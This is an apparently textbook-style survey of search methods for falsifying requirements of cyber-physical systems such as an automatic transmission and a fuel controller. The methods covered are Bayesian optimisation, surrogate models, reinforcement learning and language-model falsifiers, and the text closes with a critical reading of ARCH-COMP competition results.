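When simulations are slow, it can be worth using more computing time to choose each input. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to pick the next input. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar scores. It gives every untried input a predicted score and a measure of the prediction's uncertainty.

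A function called the kernel says how closely related the scores of two inputs should be, here from 1 for identical inputs down to 0. Let **f** be the list of past scores, *K* the table of kernel values between past inputs, and **k** the list of kernel values between the new input and each past one. If scores have mean 0 and variance 1 before any simulation, the prediction for the new input is

- mean: **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**f**
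- variance: 1 − **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**k**

After a single run with a score of −1, an input with a kernel value of 0.8 has a predicted score of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. An input with a kernel value of 0.1 has a predicted score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of almost 1, so the first run provides very little information about it.

An acquisition rule then weighs low predictions against high uncertainty, and different rules can select different inputs. Suppose the best score so far is 4. Input A has a predicted score of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and input B has a predicted score of 6 with a standard deviation of 4. Expected improvement, a popular rule, calculates how much an input should lower the best score on average, counting a worse score as no improvement. It gives 1.00 for A and 0.79 for B, so it picks A. But A has about one chance in a billion of scoring below zero, while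 B has a 7% chance. A rule that subtracts two standard deviations from the prediction would pick B.

Any negative score falsifies the requirement, so Ramezani adapted the acquisition rule to search for violations instead of the global minimum.

Bayesian optimisation works less well when there are many numbers to choose, typically more than about 15. Splitting each range in half gives 1,024 boxes for ten numbers but over a million for twenty, so most of the space stays far from any simulated input. The model's predictions are then uncertain almost everywhere, and the acquisition rule may keep choosing inputs in unexplored regions instead of near good results. Inverting *K* also takes about eight times as long when the number of simulations doubles.

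One remedy is to model only a small part of the space. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, tested TuRBO, which fits its model inside a box around the best input so far. The box doubles in size after a series of improvements and halves after a series of failures. If the box becomes too small, TuRBO starts again elsewhere. They also tested πBO, which lets an engineer favour regions that seem likely to contain a violation, such as those with a wide-open throttle.

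TuRBO found violations of some requirements that had been hard for line-search falsification, a simpler method that searches along random lines and favours extreme values. Across the benchmark problems in Ramezani's thesis, however, line search generally did better, and the mix of corners and random inputs was best on some easy problems. A sophisticated model is most useful when violations are rare and lie away from the ends of the input ranges.

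### Several requirements at once

Each simulation produces all the signals, so engineers often test several requirements together by joining them with "and". This brings back the scale problem. If the margin on a speed limit is 5 mph, cutting the margin on an engine limit from 400 rpm to 50 leaves the combined score at 5.

ConBO (conjunctive Bayesian optimisation) deals with this by modelling each requirement's score separately. Each simulation updates all the models, and the search uses their predictions to choose the next input. In the example, the engine model would reflect the drop from 400 to 50 and could direct the search towards a violation of the engine limit. The individual scores are also easier to model than the combined score, which has a sharp corner wherever the lowest score switches from one requirement to another. Separate modelling has no benefit when there is only one requirement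 and it cannot be split into parts.

### Fixing the input one segment at a time

None of these optimisers uses the fact that the ten numbers form signals over time, so a new input may improve the last part of the run but spoil a first part that was already good. Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification*, avoid this by searching for the first segment of the input, fixing the best one, then searching for the second, and so on.

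This makes the search space much smaller. With ten possible values for each of five segments, there are 100,000 complete inputs, but time-staging chooses a value for one segment at a time, so it considers only 50 options. Time-staging loses nothing if a better beginning always leads to a better whole. That is roughly true of a speed limit, since a car that is faster after six seconds usually has a head start. The method can fail if the violation needs a beginning that looks poor at first.

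Ernst and colleagues tested the idea on the transmission, using five segments. Ordinary searches could use up to 150 simulations, and staged ones had 30 per segment. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded, first without staging and then with it. Their version of Nelder–Mead is deterministic, so its 20 runs are identical.

| Requirement | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | Nelder–Mead |
|---|---|---|---|
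| Speed stays below 120 for 30 seconds | 20 → 15 | 5 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Speed is at least 30 in third gear | 20 → 16 | 7 → 16 | 0 → 20 |
| Speed is outside 53–57 at some moment from 10 to 30 seconds | 0 → 11 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 20 |
| Reaching 50 within 10 seconds takes more than 2,520 rpm | 0 → 3 | 5 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The clearest gain was on the third requirement. To violate it, the driver must bring the car into a narrow speed band within ten seconds and hold it there for another twenty. The search can do these tasks one after the other. In the first row, staging helped simulated annealing, which otherwise explores a lot and makes slow progress. It hindered CMA-ES, which already succeeded every time without it.

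A fixed number of simulations per segment can be wasteful. In another version, the search moves on to the next segment once 15 simulations in a row have failed to lower the score. This usually saved time but did not consistently find more violations.

### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds the input segment by segment, as time-staging does, but it can return to earlier choices, which time-staging never does. Zhang, Ernst and others applied it to falsification in 2018. They divide the range of each input into a few regions, and each branch of the tree assigns a region to the next segment, such as a throttle between 67 and 100 for the first ten seconds. An ordinary optimiser then runs a few simulations within the chosen regions, and the search records the best score on every branch that led there.

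To choose a branch, the search adds a bonus to the results so far. A standard formula is

value + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where the value is higher for lower scores, *N* is the number of visits to the parent, *n* is the number of visits to this branch, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose the search has visited one branch 16 times, with a value of 0.7, and another 4 times, with a value of 0.6. With *c* = 0.5, the totals are 0.92 and 1.03, so it tries the second branch next even though the first has done better.

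Finer regions describe the input more precisely but leave fewer simulations for each path. Three throttle regions and five segments give 243 paths, so a budget of 1,500 simulations would allow only about six per path if the search visited all of them.

ForeSee's tree search works on the formula instead of the input. At each "and" or "or", the tree has a branch for each part whose margin QB-robustness could measure. For AT6a, the search can run a few simulations with the margin on car speed and a few with the margin on engine speed, then run more with whichever gives better results.

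### Covering the space before searching locally

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, find promising regions of the input space, then start CMA-ES from the best points in them. Their method divides the space into a grid of small cells and simulates some random inputs. Once a region contains enough simulated inputs, the method cuts it in two at a threshold on one of the numbers that define an input, such as a pedal angle of 25 at the third control point. It chooses the cut that best separates scores below the region's average from scores above it. It always places new inputs in empty cells, favouring regions with low scores or poor coverage.

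They measure coverage as log(occupied cells) / log(all cells), which can make a search look more thorough than it is. Their test on Toyota's fuel controller used ten numbers, each with its range divided into ten intervals, which makes 10¹⁰ cells. Simulating inputs in 1,000 of those cells gives a coverage of 0.3, although the search has visited only one cell in ten million.

The method found a violation in all four runs on the fuel controller, after 35 to 48 minutes. CMA-ES on its own got stuck every time and found nothing in 83 minutes. Random sampling that avoided occupied cells succeeded twice, once in under five minutes, so luck plays a large part in such small comparisons. On a transmission requirement, the method succeeded in all four runs, CMA-ES in two and random sampling in none.

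In all eight successful runs, the search found the violation only after switching to CMA-ES. The first phase seems to have helped mainly by providing a good starting point.

Adimoolam and colleagues also prove that the method will eventually find a violation if the score changes continuously with the input, every input in a small region around some counterexample also violates the requirement, and the grid is fine enough. But nobody knows in advance how fine the grid must be, and a gearbox can make the score discontinuous.

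### Restarts, budgets and stuck searches

A search trapped in a local minimum can waste the rest of its budget, so it often helps to split the budget among several independent starts. In Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' comparison, simulated annealing found a violation of the 120 mph limit in 52% of runs of at most 300 simulations each. Five such runs would use at most 1,500 simulations and have a 97% chance of finding at least one violation. Restarts are less useful if each one is too short to make progress. CMA-ES with a population of ten completes only ten rounds in 100 simulations, which may not be enough for its sampling distribution to adapt.

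Corners and random inputs are a sensible starting point because they are easy to set up and can run in parallel. Abbas and colleagues similarly recommend random sampling early in a design, when faults are common, and a guided search once the easy faults are gone.

The tester also has to decide when to stop the search. In the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *PSY-TaLiRo*), the user sets the number of runs and the number of simulations per run. A run can end at the first violation or continue to look for lower scores until it has used all its simulations. Continuing is worthwhile if, for example, the first counterexample exceeds a limit by only 0.2 mph and the model's error may be larger.

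An engineer who only wants a counterexample can stop after one successful run, but comparing two search methods takes many runs of each. A method that succeeds in only 74% of runs still has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in ten out of ten, so ten straight successes are not conclusive. Repeating a deterministic search adds no information unless the starting point changes.

A plot of the best score against the number of simulations shows when progress has stopped, but the tester needs the individual scores to see why. If new inputs in every direction score slightly worse than the best one, the search is probably in a local minimum, and restarting or sampling more widely may help it escape. If clearly different inputs all have exactly the same score, the search is on a plateau. A restart may land on the same plateau, so changing the score or the input format may work better.

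The critical time can help explain a plateau. In Ramezani's cruise-control example, the critical time was the very start of the run, which no choice of accelerations could affect.

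## Searching with surrogate models, reinforcement learning and language models

A numerical optimiser usually uses only one number from each simulation, the score. Other methods use more information. Surrogate methods learn how the system behaves from whole traces, reinforcement learning uses the system's outputs during a run, and a language model can use the names of inputs, such as "throttle".

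### A cheap copy of the system

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the system, fitted to simulation data and searched in the system's place. It is most useful when simulations are slow. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) tested a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day. The inputs are the temperatures of four components, with 16 control points each. One requirement is that the satellite's orientation stay within 2 degrees of its target for 24 hours.

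Their tool, ARIsTEO, works in a loop:

1. Simulate the original model and fit a surrogate to the resulting traces.
2. Search the surrogate for a violation with an ordinary falsifier.
3. Simulate the original model with the input that the search found. If this also violates the requirement, stop.
4. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious. Add the new trace to the data, refit the surrogate and go back to step 2.

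The search in step 2 can run the surrogate thousands of times, but each pass through the loop needs only one more simulation of the original. A poor surrogate can waste simulations, but step 3 prevents it from producing a false alarm.

ARIsTEO uses system identification, a set of techniques for building a model from measured inputs and outputs. In the 2026 competition, its surrogate predicted each output from two earlier outputs and two earlier inputs. For one input *u* and one output *y*, with time counted in steps, such a model is

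*y*(*t*) = *a*₁*y*(*t*−1) + *a*₂*y*(*t*−2) + *b*₁*u*(*t*−2) + *b*₂*u*(*t*−3)

Fitting it means choosing the four coefficients that best reproduce the traces.

On five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than S-TaLiRo and took 31% less time to find them. On the satellite model, it found violations of all three requirements, in about four hours each, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours. But three simulations of that model take more than four hours, so almost any direct search would have failed. The satellite result therefore shows that some approximation is necessary, but doesn't establish that ARIsTEO's is especially accurate.

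In a linear model, the combined effect of two pedal movements is the sum of their separate effects. The transmission often doesn't behave this way, because slightly more throttle can trigger a gear change. That may be why ARIsTEO never found a violation of AT6b or AT6c in the free format of the 2026 competition, although random sampling found violations of both in every run.

### Making the model linear by adding variables

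Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, also use a linear surrogate but give it extra variables. The idea behind their tool, FReaK, goes back to a 1931 paper by Bernard Koopman. Suppose a system follows

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* and d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *x*²

The second equation is nonlinear because of *x*². If *z* stands for *x*², then d*z*/d*t* = 2*x* · d*x*/d*t* = −2*z*, and d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *z*. The system is now linear in *x*, *y* and *z*.

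A linear surrogate is much easier to search. Each output at each moment is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the input, so "the speed at 20 seconds is at least 120" becomes a linear inequality in the pedal values. FReaK computes the surrogate's reachable set, which contains every state it can reach under permitted inputs. It then combines this set with the requirement in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent choices. For example, yes/no variables can select the moment at which the car exceeds a 120 mph speed limit.

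The solver returns the surrogate's least robust trajectory. FReaK then simulates the original system with the same input and refits the surrogate if the requirement holds. On 16 of 19 benchmarks from the 2022 competition, FReaK needed fewer simulations than any participating tool. In the 2025 results listed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it falsified AT51 in every free-format run, after 8.7 simulations on average, although random sampling nearly always fails to falsify this requirement.

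The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of yes/no variables. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) presents an encoding that uses weights instead of these variables.

Adding variables does not always make a system exactly linear. If d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*², then *x*² changes at the rate 2*x*² − 2*x*³, so the model also needs *x*³, then *x*⁴, and so on without end. The surrogate has to leave out some of these powers, so it is only approximate.

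### Decision trees and state machines

A surrogate can also predict the score directly, without predicting the trace, as the model in Bayesian optimisation does. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) does this with a decision tree in the tool FlexiFal. The tree sorts runs by comparing one input number at a time with a threshold until each run reaches a leaf. Each leaf predicts the average score of the runs in it.

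The algorithm, DTFal, picks a leaf with a negative prediction or, if there is none, the leaf with the prediction closest to zero. It then collects the conditions on the path to that leaf, such as "phi > 7.525 and psi > 5.38" in one example. An engineer can read these conditions as a rough explanation of which inputs are likely to violate the requirement. DTFal simulates random inputs that meet the conditions, and if it finds too few violations, it adds the new runs to the data and rebuilds the tree.

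Kundu and colleagues use their software library's default settings, under which the tree keeps splitting until all the runs in a leaf have the same score. The tree can then predict a negative score for a leaf only if a run in that leaf has already violated the requirement. Until a run does so, DTFal amounts to random sampling in a box around the best run so far. The tree is more useful afterwards, for finding further counterexamples.

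DTFal also has to simulate a set of runs before it can build its first tree. In the 2026 competition, it needed 75 simulations to violate AT53, compared with 1.5 for random sampling in the same format. Khandait and colleagues report that DTFal's team chose the number of initial runs by trial and error to keep it low, so the results may overstate how well the method would perform on a new system.

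FlexiFal can instead fit a neural network to the traces and search it with algorithms designed to fool neural networks. This takes much more computing time; for the transmission, training took four hours on ten million data points.

FalCAuN, another competition tool, uses a finite state machine as its surrogate. For the transmission, it allows only three throttle values and two brake values, which can change every two seconds. A model checker then searches the machine for a violation. FalCAuN can reuse the machine for other requirements, but it ignores some of what happens between samples, so the competition's independent check rejected some of its counterexamples.

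### Neural differential equations and optimal control

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, argue that linear surrogates such as FReaK's struggle with systems that have several resting points or repeating cycles. Their tool, FalConN, learns a nonlinear differential equation:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*_known(*x*, *u*, *t*) + *f*_learned(*x*, *u*, *t*)

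The first term contains any physics the engineer already knows, and the second is a neural network. Training solves the equation, compares the solution with the recorded traces and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

FalConN then looks for a short formula that reproduces what the network has learned, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines. The formula has exact derivatives, so an optimiser can calculate how the score changes with every input value, which a black-box simulator does not reveal. The search becomes an optimal control problem. The optimiser chooses the inputs *u*ₖ and states *x*ₖ at every time step to minimise a smooth version of robustness, subject to

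*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) and *u*_min ≤ *u*ₖ ≤ *u*_max

FalConN simulates the original system with the resulting input. If the requirement holds, it adds the trace to its data and trains a new network from scratch.

Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the competition's levitating magnet, with at most ten simulations per run. It found violations of two of the three requirements in every run, after 3.0 and 2.4 simulations on average, and of the third in six of ten runs. Most competition tools needed far more simulations, but their inputs were more restricted. For the first two requirements, FalConN could change the magnet's target position every 0.2 seconds, while the competition's free format allowed changes only every three seconds. FalConN's counterexamples relied on frequent changes, so some may have been invalid in the competition.

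FalConN cannot yet handle systems that switch between modes, which rules out the transmission.

### How accurate a surrogate has to be

A surrogate only has to be accurate near the runs that the search selects. In one FalConN run, the optimiser predicted a robustness of −2.13, and the original system's robustness was −2.01. The error of 0.12 didn't matter because the violation was so large, but if the predicted robustness had been −0.1, the same error could have meant that the original system didn't violate the requirement.

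ARIsTEO's linear model is most likely to be accurate enough when the system stays near one operating point. FalConN's equation can describe smooth nonlinear behaviour over a wider range. FReaK's success on the gear requirements shows that even an approximate model of a system with abrupt switches can be accurate enough to find violations. DTFal's tree is the crudest model, but it only has to identify a promising region.

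Spurious counterexamples are useful because they add data where the surrogate was wrong. A surrogate that misses a violation is harder to correct because nothing draws the search to the region where the violation occurs. FReaK and FalConN reduce this problem by simulating the lowest-scoring trajectory even if the surrogate predicts that it satisfies the requirement. If refitting keeps producing spurious counterexamples, the surrogate probably has the wrong form, and a more flexible model may help more than further data.

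### Choosing the input during the run

The methods so far mostly fix the whole input before the simulation starts. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that learns by trial and error) chooses the input during the simulation. It sets the pedals for the first few seconds, receives the vehicle speed, engine speed and gear, sets the pedals for the next few seconds, and so on. After each step it also receives a reward, which is higher if the run is moving towards a violation. Over many runs, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next input from the current outputs, to maximize the total reward.

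*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculates the reward from robustness. It covers requirements of the form "always φ", where φ depends only on what has happened so far, so the reward is available at every step and one simulation provides many training examples. A policy can also react to events, for example by releasing the throttle as soon as the gearbox shifts.

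But the outputs may not contain everything the agent needs. For example, the gearbox counts how long the speed has been past its threshold but does not output that count. *Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robustness Falsification of Partially Observable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) deals with such systems.

Ordinary robustness can also make a poor reward. Suppose the car reaches 118 mph after 12 seconds, slows to 60 and then accelerates to 100. The robustness of the speed limit depends on the highest speed so far, so it stays at 2 from the 12th second onwards, and the agent gets no credit for accelerating again.

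CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, instead bases its reward on causation, meaning how close the current part of the trace comes to causing a violation. For the speed limit, the margin is 120 minus the current speed. In the example, it is 60 when the car has slowed down and 20 when it reaches 100 mph, so the agent can learn that pressing the throttle helped. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward to train controllers that satisfy a requirement.

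CRLFal trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the next input based on the current outputs, and the critic estimates the total future reward that the input will bring. This total discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Training shifts the actor towards inputs with higher estimates.

CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per run, although the competition allows 1,500. The table shows some of its results in the fixed format. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those runs in brackets. CC4 is a requirement on the gap between the last two cars in a line of five.

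| Requirement | CRLFal | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| AT51, first gear | 10 (40.7) | 10 (20.5) |
| AT53, third gear | 10 (13) | 10 (1.5) |
| AT6b, speed with a slow engine | 10 (53.3) | 10 (472.2) |
| CC4, gap between cars | 8 (43.6) | 0 |

The agent has to learn before it can outperform random sampling, so it is a poor choice when violations are common. On harder requirements, it saved a great many simulations. These results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the causation reward, because the competition did not include a version of CRLFal with an ordinary reward.

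### Language models as falsifiers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool, LLM-Falsifier, puts a language model in place of the optimiser. Its full prompt contains:

- the requirement as an STL formula, with an instruction to violate it
- the names and ranges of the inputs, such as "Throttle level at t=0.0s", and the names of the relevant outputs
- the ten most recent inputs with their scores
- the outputs of those runs, sampled at the times of the control points
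- the critical time of each run, which is the moment that fixed its score, and the outputs at that moment

The language model returns one input. The tool simulates it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The tool does no random runs at the start, so the model makes its first proposal without any scores.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on 21 requirements from the free format, with ten runs per requirement and at most 100 simulations per run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the results with the 2025 competition's, ranking tools by the number of successful runs and then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six of those 14, including the 120 mph limit, its first proposal was a counterexample in every run.

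LLM-Falsifier's lead over FReaK was sometimes small. On AT6b, it needed 4.7 simulations and FReaK needed 6.2. The difference was much larger on a requirement that all four gaps in the line of cars stay above a minimum, where LLM-Falsifier needed 9.0 simulations and FReaK needed 110.5. Besides its failures on AT51 and AT54, LLM-Falsifier never violated the steam condenser's requirement or one of the magnet's. It violated another magnet requirement in only one run, whereas random sampling violated it in all ten, after 38.6 simulations on average. The lower cap may explain some of these failures, but not those on this last requirement.

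### Do the names explain the results?

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to meaningful names. To test this, they started with a prompt with only numbered inputs, their ranges and past scores, then added information in three stages. They used GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, to save money. The table gives successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

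| Requirement | Numbers only | + formula and names | + outputs | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, speed limit | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6a, speed with a slow engine | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) |
| CC5, gaps between cars | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx, magnet | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

On AT1, almost all the improvement came with the names and the formula. That makes sense, since anyone who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle and no brake. Given the same problem, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote in its reasoning, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

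But the second stage added the formula as well as the names, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Keeping the formula but calling the signals *u*₁ and *y*₁ would separate them. Names also matter much less on other requirements. On AT6a, where the driver has to accelerate quickly without revving the engine, the outputs and critical times made a bigger difference. On CC5, the extra information made the results worse. On NNx, the first proposal was a counterexample even without names or a formula, so one of the six single-simulation successes probably did not depend on understanding the system.

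The language models may also have been trained on these problems. The transmission requirements have been public since 2015, and the competition publishes its benchmark models and formulas. Its reports also contain hints in English. For example, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists ATheNA's hand-written scores, and the one for AT1 favours high throttle and little braking.

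There is no direct evidence that the models reproduced answers from their training data. Full throttle is an obvious guess, and LLM-Falsifier failed on AT51 even though the same list gives approximate throttle settings for it. That report may have appeared too late to be in the training data. A test on an unpublished system would be more convincing, ideally run with both its real signal names and meaningless ones.

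### Costs and newer models

LLM-Falsifier needs fewer simulations but takes longer to choose each one. On the transmission, an iteration took an average of 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini, 11 seconds with GPT-5 nano and 4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. The model providers charged roughly $100 for the whole evaluation.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each simulation takes. On AT6b, random sampling needed 251 simulations and LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7. If a simulation takes one second, random sampling finishes in about four minutes and LLM-Falsifier in more than six. If a simulation takes one minute, random sampling needs over four hours and LLM-Falsifier about 11 minutes.

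Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published their results in September 2026, but all three models date from 2025. GPT-5 mini, which they ran with more reasoning, did better than the other two on most of the difficult requirements, so current models may well do better still.

GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, uses the full GPT-5 model with little reasoning. It asks the model for up to eight inputs at a time and simulates those that are valid and new. The prompt includes the formula, the original signal names and past scores. The model gives a short reason for each proposal and names the earlier run it builds on, so an engineer can later see whether the search was exploring or refining.

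In the fixed format, GLLMPro found a violation of the 120 mph limit with its first simulation in all ten runs. It found a violation of the pacemaker's requirement after 4.8 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in only six runs and averaged 576 simulations. But on AT54, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling. On AT6b, it succeeded in nine runs after an average of 317 simulations, compared with 4.7 for LLM-Falsifier. The two tools used different models and input formats, but the gap fits the finding that outputs and critical times help on this kind of requirement.

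## Choosing a search method: what the yearly competition shows

The ARCH-COMP competition is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of falsification tools. In 2026, eight tools entered: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. CRLFal and GLLMPro were new. FReaK, which had the best results on nearly all the free-format requirements in 2025, did not take part.

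### The competition as an experiment

The teams agree on the models and requirements, run their tools on their own computers and send in the inputs they find. Because most searches involve chance, each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. In 2020 the rules allowed 50 runs of at most 300 simulations (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report*). The higher limit gives a search more time on difficult requirements, but having fewer runs makes the measured success rate less precise. If a tool's true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points with ten runs and 7 with fifty.

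Khandait and colleagues report how many runs found a violation and the mean and median number of simulations in those runs. They also replayed the submitted inputs on a separate checker, which rejected some of them.

The competition reports one table of results for each input format. CRLFal and FlexiFal accept only the fixed format, so the organisers also copied their results into the free-format table, where they can mislead readers. On AT51, the first-gear requirement, random sampling needs fewer simulations than CRLFal when it too can use inputs that jump, but the free-format table makes CRLFal look far better.

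The competition does not compare running times, because the teams use different computers and different versions of MATLAB. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues add that the tools need different hardware. For example, training a surrogate benefits from a graphics processor, while the solvers in other tools run on an ordinary processor.

Counting simulations avoids this problem but ignores all other computing. ARIsTEO may run its surrogate up to 1,500 times per run, and GLLMPro spends time waiting for its language model, but neither counts towards the result. The organisers want to bring back a measure of the share of total time spent on simulation. They already report it for Part-X, another search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, where it ranges from 39% to 96% depending on the requirement.

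### Easy and hard requirements

The table gives some of the fixed-format results, as successful runs out of ten with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means no result. FalCAuN is missing because it does not support this format. AT1 is the 120 mph limit, AT2 limits engine speed, and AFC27 concerns the fuel controller's recovery after a sudden throttle change. CC1 and CC4 concern the gap between the last two cars in a line of five. CC1 requires that the gap never exceed 40. CC4 requires that, within 30 seconds of any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch begins in which the gap stays at least 8.

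| Tool | AT1 | AT2 | AFC27 | CC1 | CC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (18.8) | 0 | 10 (16.4) | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (22.2) | 10 (5.9) | 10 (8.5) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (83.4) | 9 (242.2) | 10 (32.5) | 1 (557) |
| CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 10 (20.7) | – | 10 (5.1) | 8 (43.6) |
| FlexiFal | – | 10 (64.0) | 10 (32.6) | 10 (192.0) | – |
| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (2.5) | 10 (38.8) | 8 (522.8) |
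| GLLMPro | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (2.4) | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (13.7) | 10 (101.8) | 10 (18.0) | 1 (1,387.3) |

The organisers declined to name a winner. No tool was clearly better than all the others, and not every team tried every requirement.

In every run in the fixed format, random sampling found violations of 14 of the 19 requirements for the transmission, the fuel controller and the line of cars. Violating these 14 is therefore weak evidence that a tool searches well, and the other five are a better test. They are AT1, AFC27, CC4, CCx (all four gaps between the cars stay above a minimum) and AFC33, which limits the fuel controller's error when the throttle is wide open.

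ForeSee is the only tool that violated all five, each in at least eight runs, but its search does not fully explain this result. On AFC33 it succeeded with its first simulation in every run, while random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations. A numerical optimiser has no information about the system before its first simulation, so ForeSee's starting point must already have been a counterexample. ForeSee also failed in three runs on AT2, which random sampling violated in every run.

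### What the averages leave out

The mean covers successful runs only, which flatters a tool that rarely succeeds. On CCx, ATheNA's mean was 46.7 simulations and ForeSee's was 102.3, but ATheNA succeeded in three runs and ForeSee in all ten. A fairer figure is the expected number of simulations until the first violation if the engineer keeps starting new runs. If a share *p* of runs succeed, after *S* simulations on average, and a failed run costs *B* simulations, this is

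*S* + *B*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the average number of failed runs before a success. With *B* = 1,500, the result is about 3,550 for ATheNA, 1,400 for random sampling and 102 for ForeSee.

ATheNA's runs were also too long. Its three successful runs took a mean of 46.7 simulations and a median of 52, so all three must have succeeded within the first 100. Restarting after 100 unsuccessful simulations would have cut the expected total to about 280.

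A few unlucky runs can also dominate a mean. On AFC27, ARIsTEO's mean was 5.9 simulations in 2026 and 231.0 in 2025 (Khandait et al., 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025*), but the medians were 4 and 5. An engineer comparing only the means might wrongly think the tool had greatly improved.

The tools also had different simulation budgets. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations. Ψ-TaLiRo had 1,500 in total for all the requirements on a model, and its mean of 1,387 on CC4 evidently includes the nine failed runs. If each failed run counts as 1,500, the successful run took about 373 simulations. Some averages in the 2025 tables are as high as 7,000, so at least one team did not keep to the limit.

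The results also don't measure the work of setting up a tool. ATheNA's developers wrote a separate score for every requirement after reverse-engineering the models, which an engineer with a large, unfamiliar model may not be able to do. This work did not always help. Their score for AT1 rewards exactly the inputs that break the speed limit, yet ATheNA never found one in either format. Full throttle exceeds the limit only narrowly, so the search probably had to get several throttle values almost exactly right, which its random changes seldom did.

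Finally, the competition requires only one counterexample per run. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault may prefer several different ones. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) therefore measures the diversity of the failing tests as well as the falsification rate.

### Synthetic benchmarks

Industrial models like those Nejati and colleagues presented are scarce, so researchers keep testing their tools on the same few systems. The requirements are not always realistic either. The organisers invented the requirements for the line of cars to see how a formula's complexity affects the search. They also set the numerical limits in several requirements so that violations would be possible but fairly hard to find. A tool's rank in the competition therefore depends partly on what the organisers thought would be difficult.

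The program FalBenchGen generates benchmarks automatically. It starts with an STL formula and traces that satisfy it, and trains a recurrent neural network to reproduce those traces. The resulting model should mostly satisfy the formula, presumably with violations where the training was imperfect. The competition has used five of these models, called SB1 to SB5, since 2025. Each turns one or two input signals into one or two outputs over 24 seconds.

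The hardest so far is SB2. At every moment in the first 18 seconds, its output *b* must either be above 90 or drop below 50 within six seconds:

G[0,18] (*b* > 90 ∨ F[0,6] *b* < 50)

A counterexample to SB2 needs an output that is at most 90 at some moment and then stays at or above 50 for six seconds. The inputs may change only every six seconds, so the search chooses four numbers per input signal. No tool found a violation in 2025 or 2026, but these results cannot show whether violations are very rare or do not exist.

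Generated models let researchers vary the formula and produce as many problems as needed, and no developers have had years to work with them. Researchers could also use them to test how much a language model relies on meaningful names, since "b" gives it no clue about the system, but GLLMPro's team reported no results on them. But a network trained on artificial traces may behave quite unlike an engine or a gearbox, so a method that does well on SB1 to SB5 still needs testing on physical models.

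### Matching the method to the problem

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues concluded that the best search and the best score depend on both the model and the requirement, and the competition results support this. A sensible first step is a search that takes little computation. In 2020, the Breach tool tried up to 64 corners of the input space, then scattered points until it had used 100 simulations, and then started Nelder–Mead from the best inputs. The organisers regarded a requirement that was consistently falsified within those 100 simulations as probably trivial. If the first 100 simulations find no violation, the choice of method depends on what makes the problem hard.

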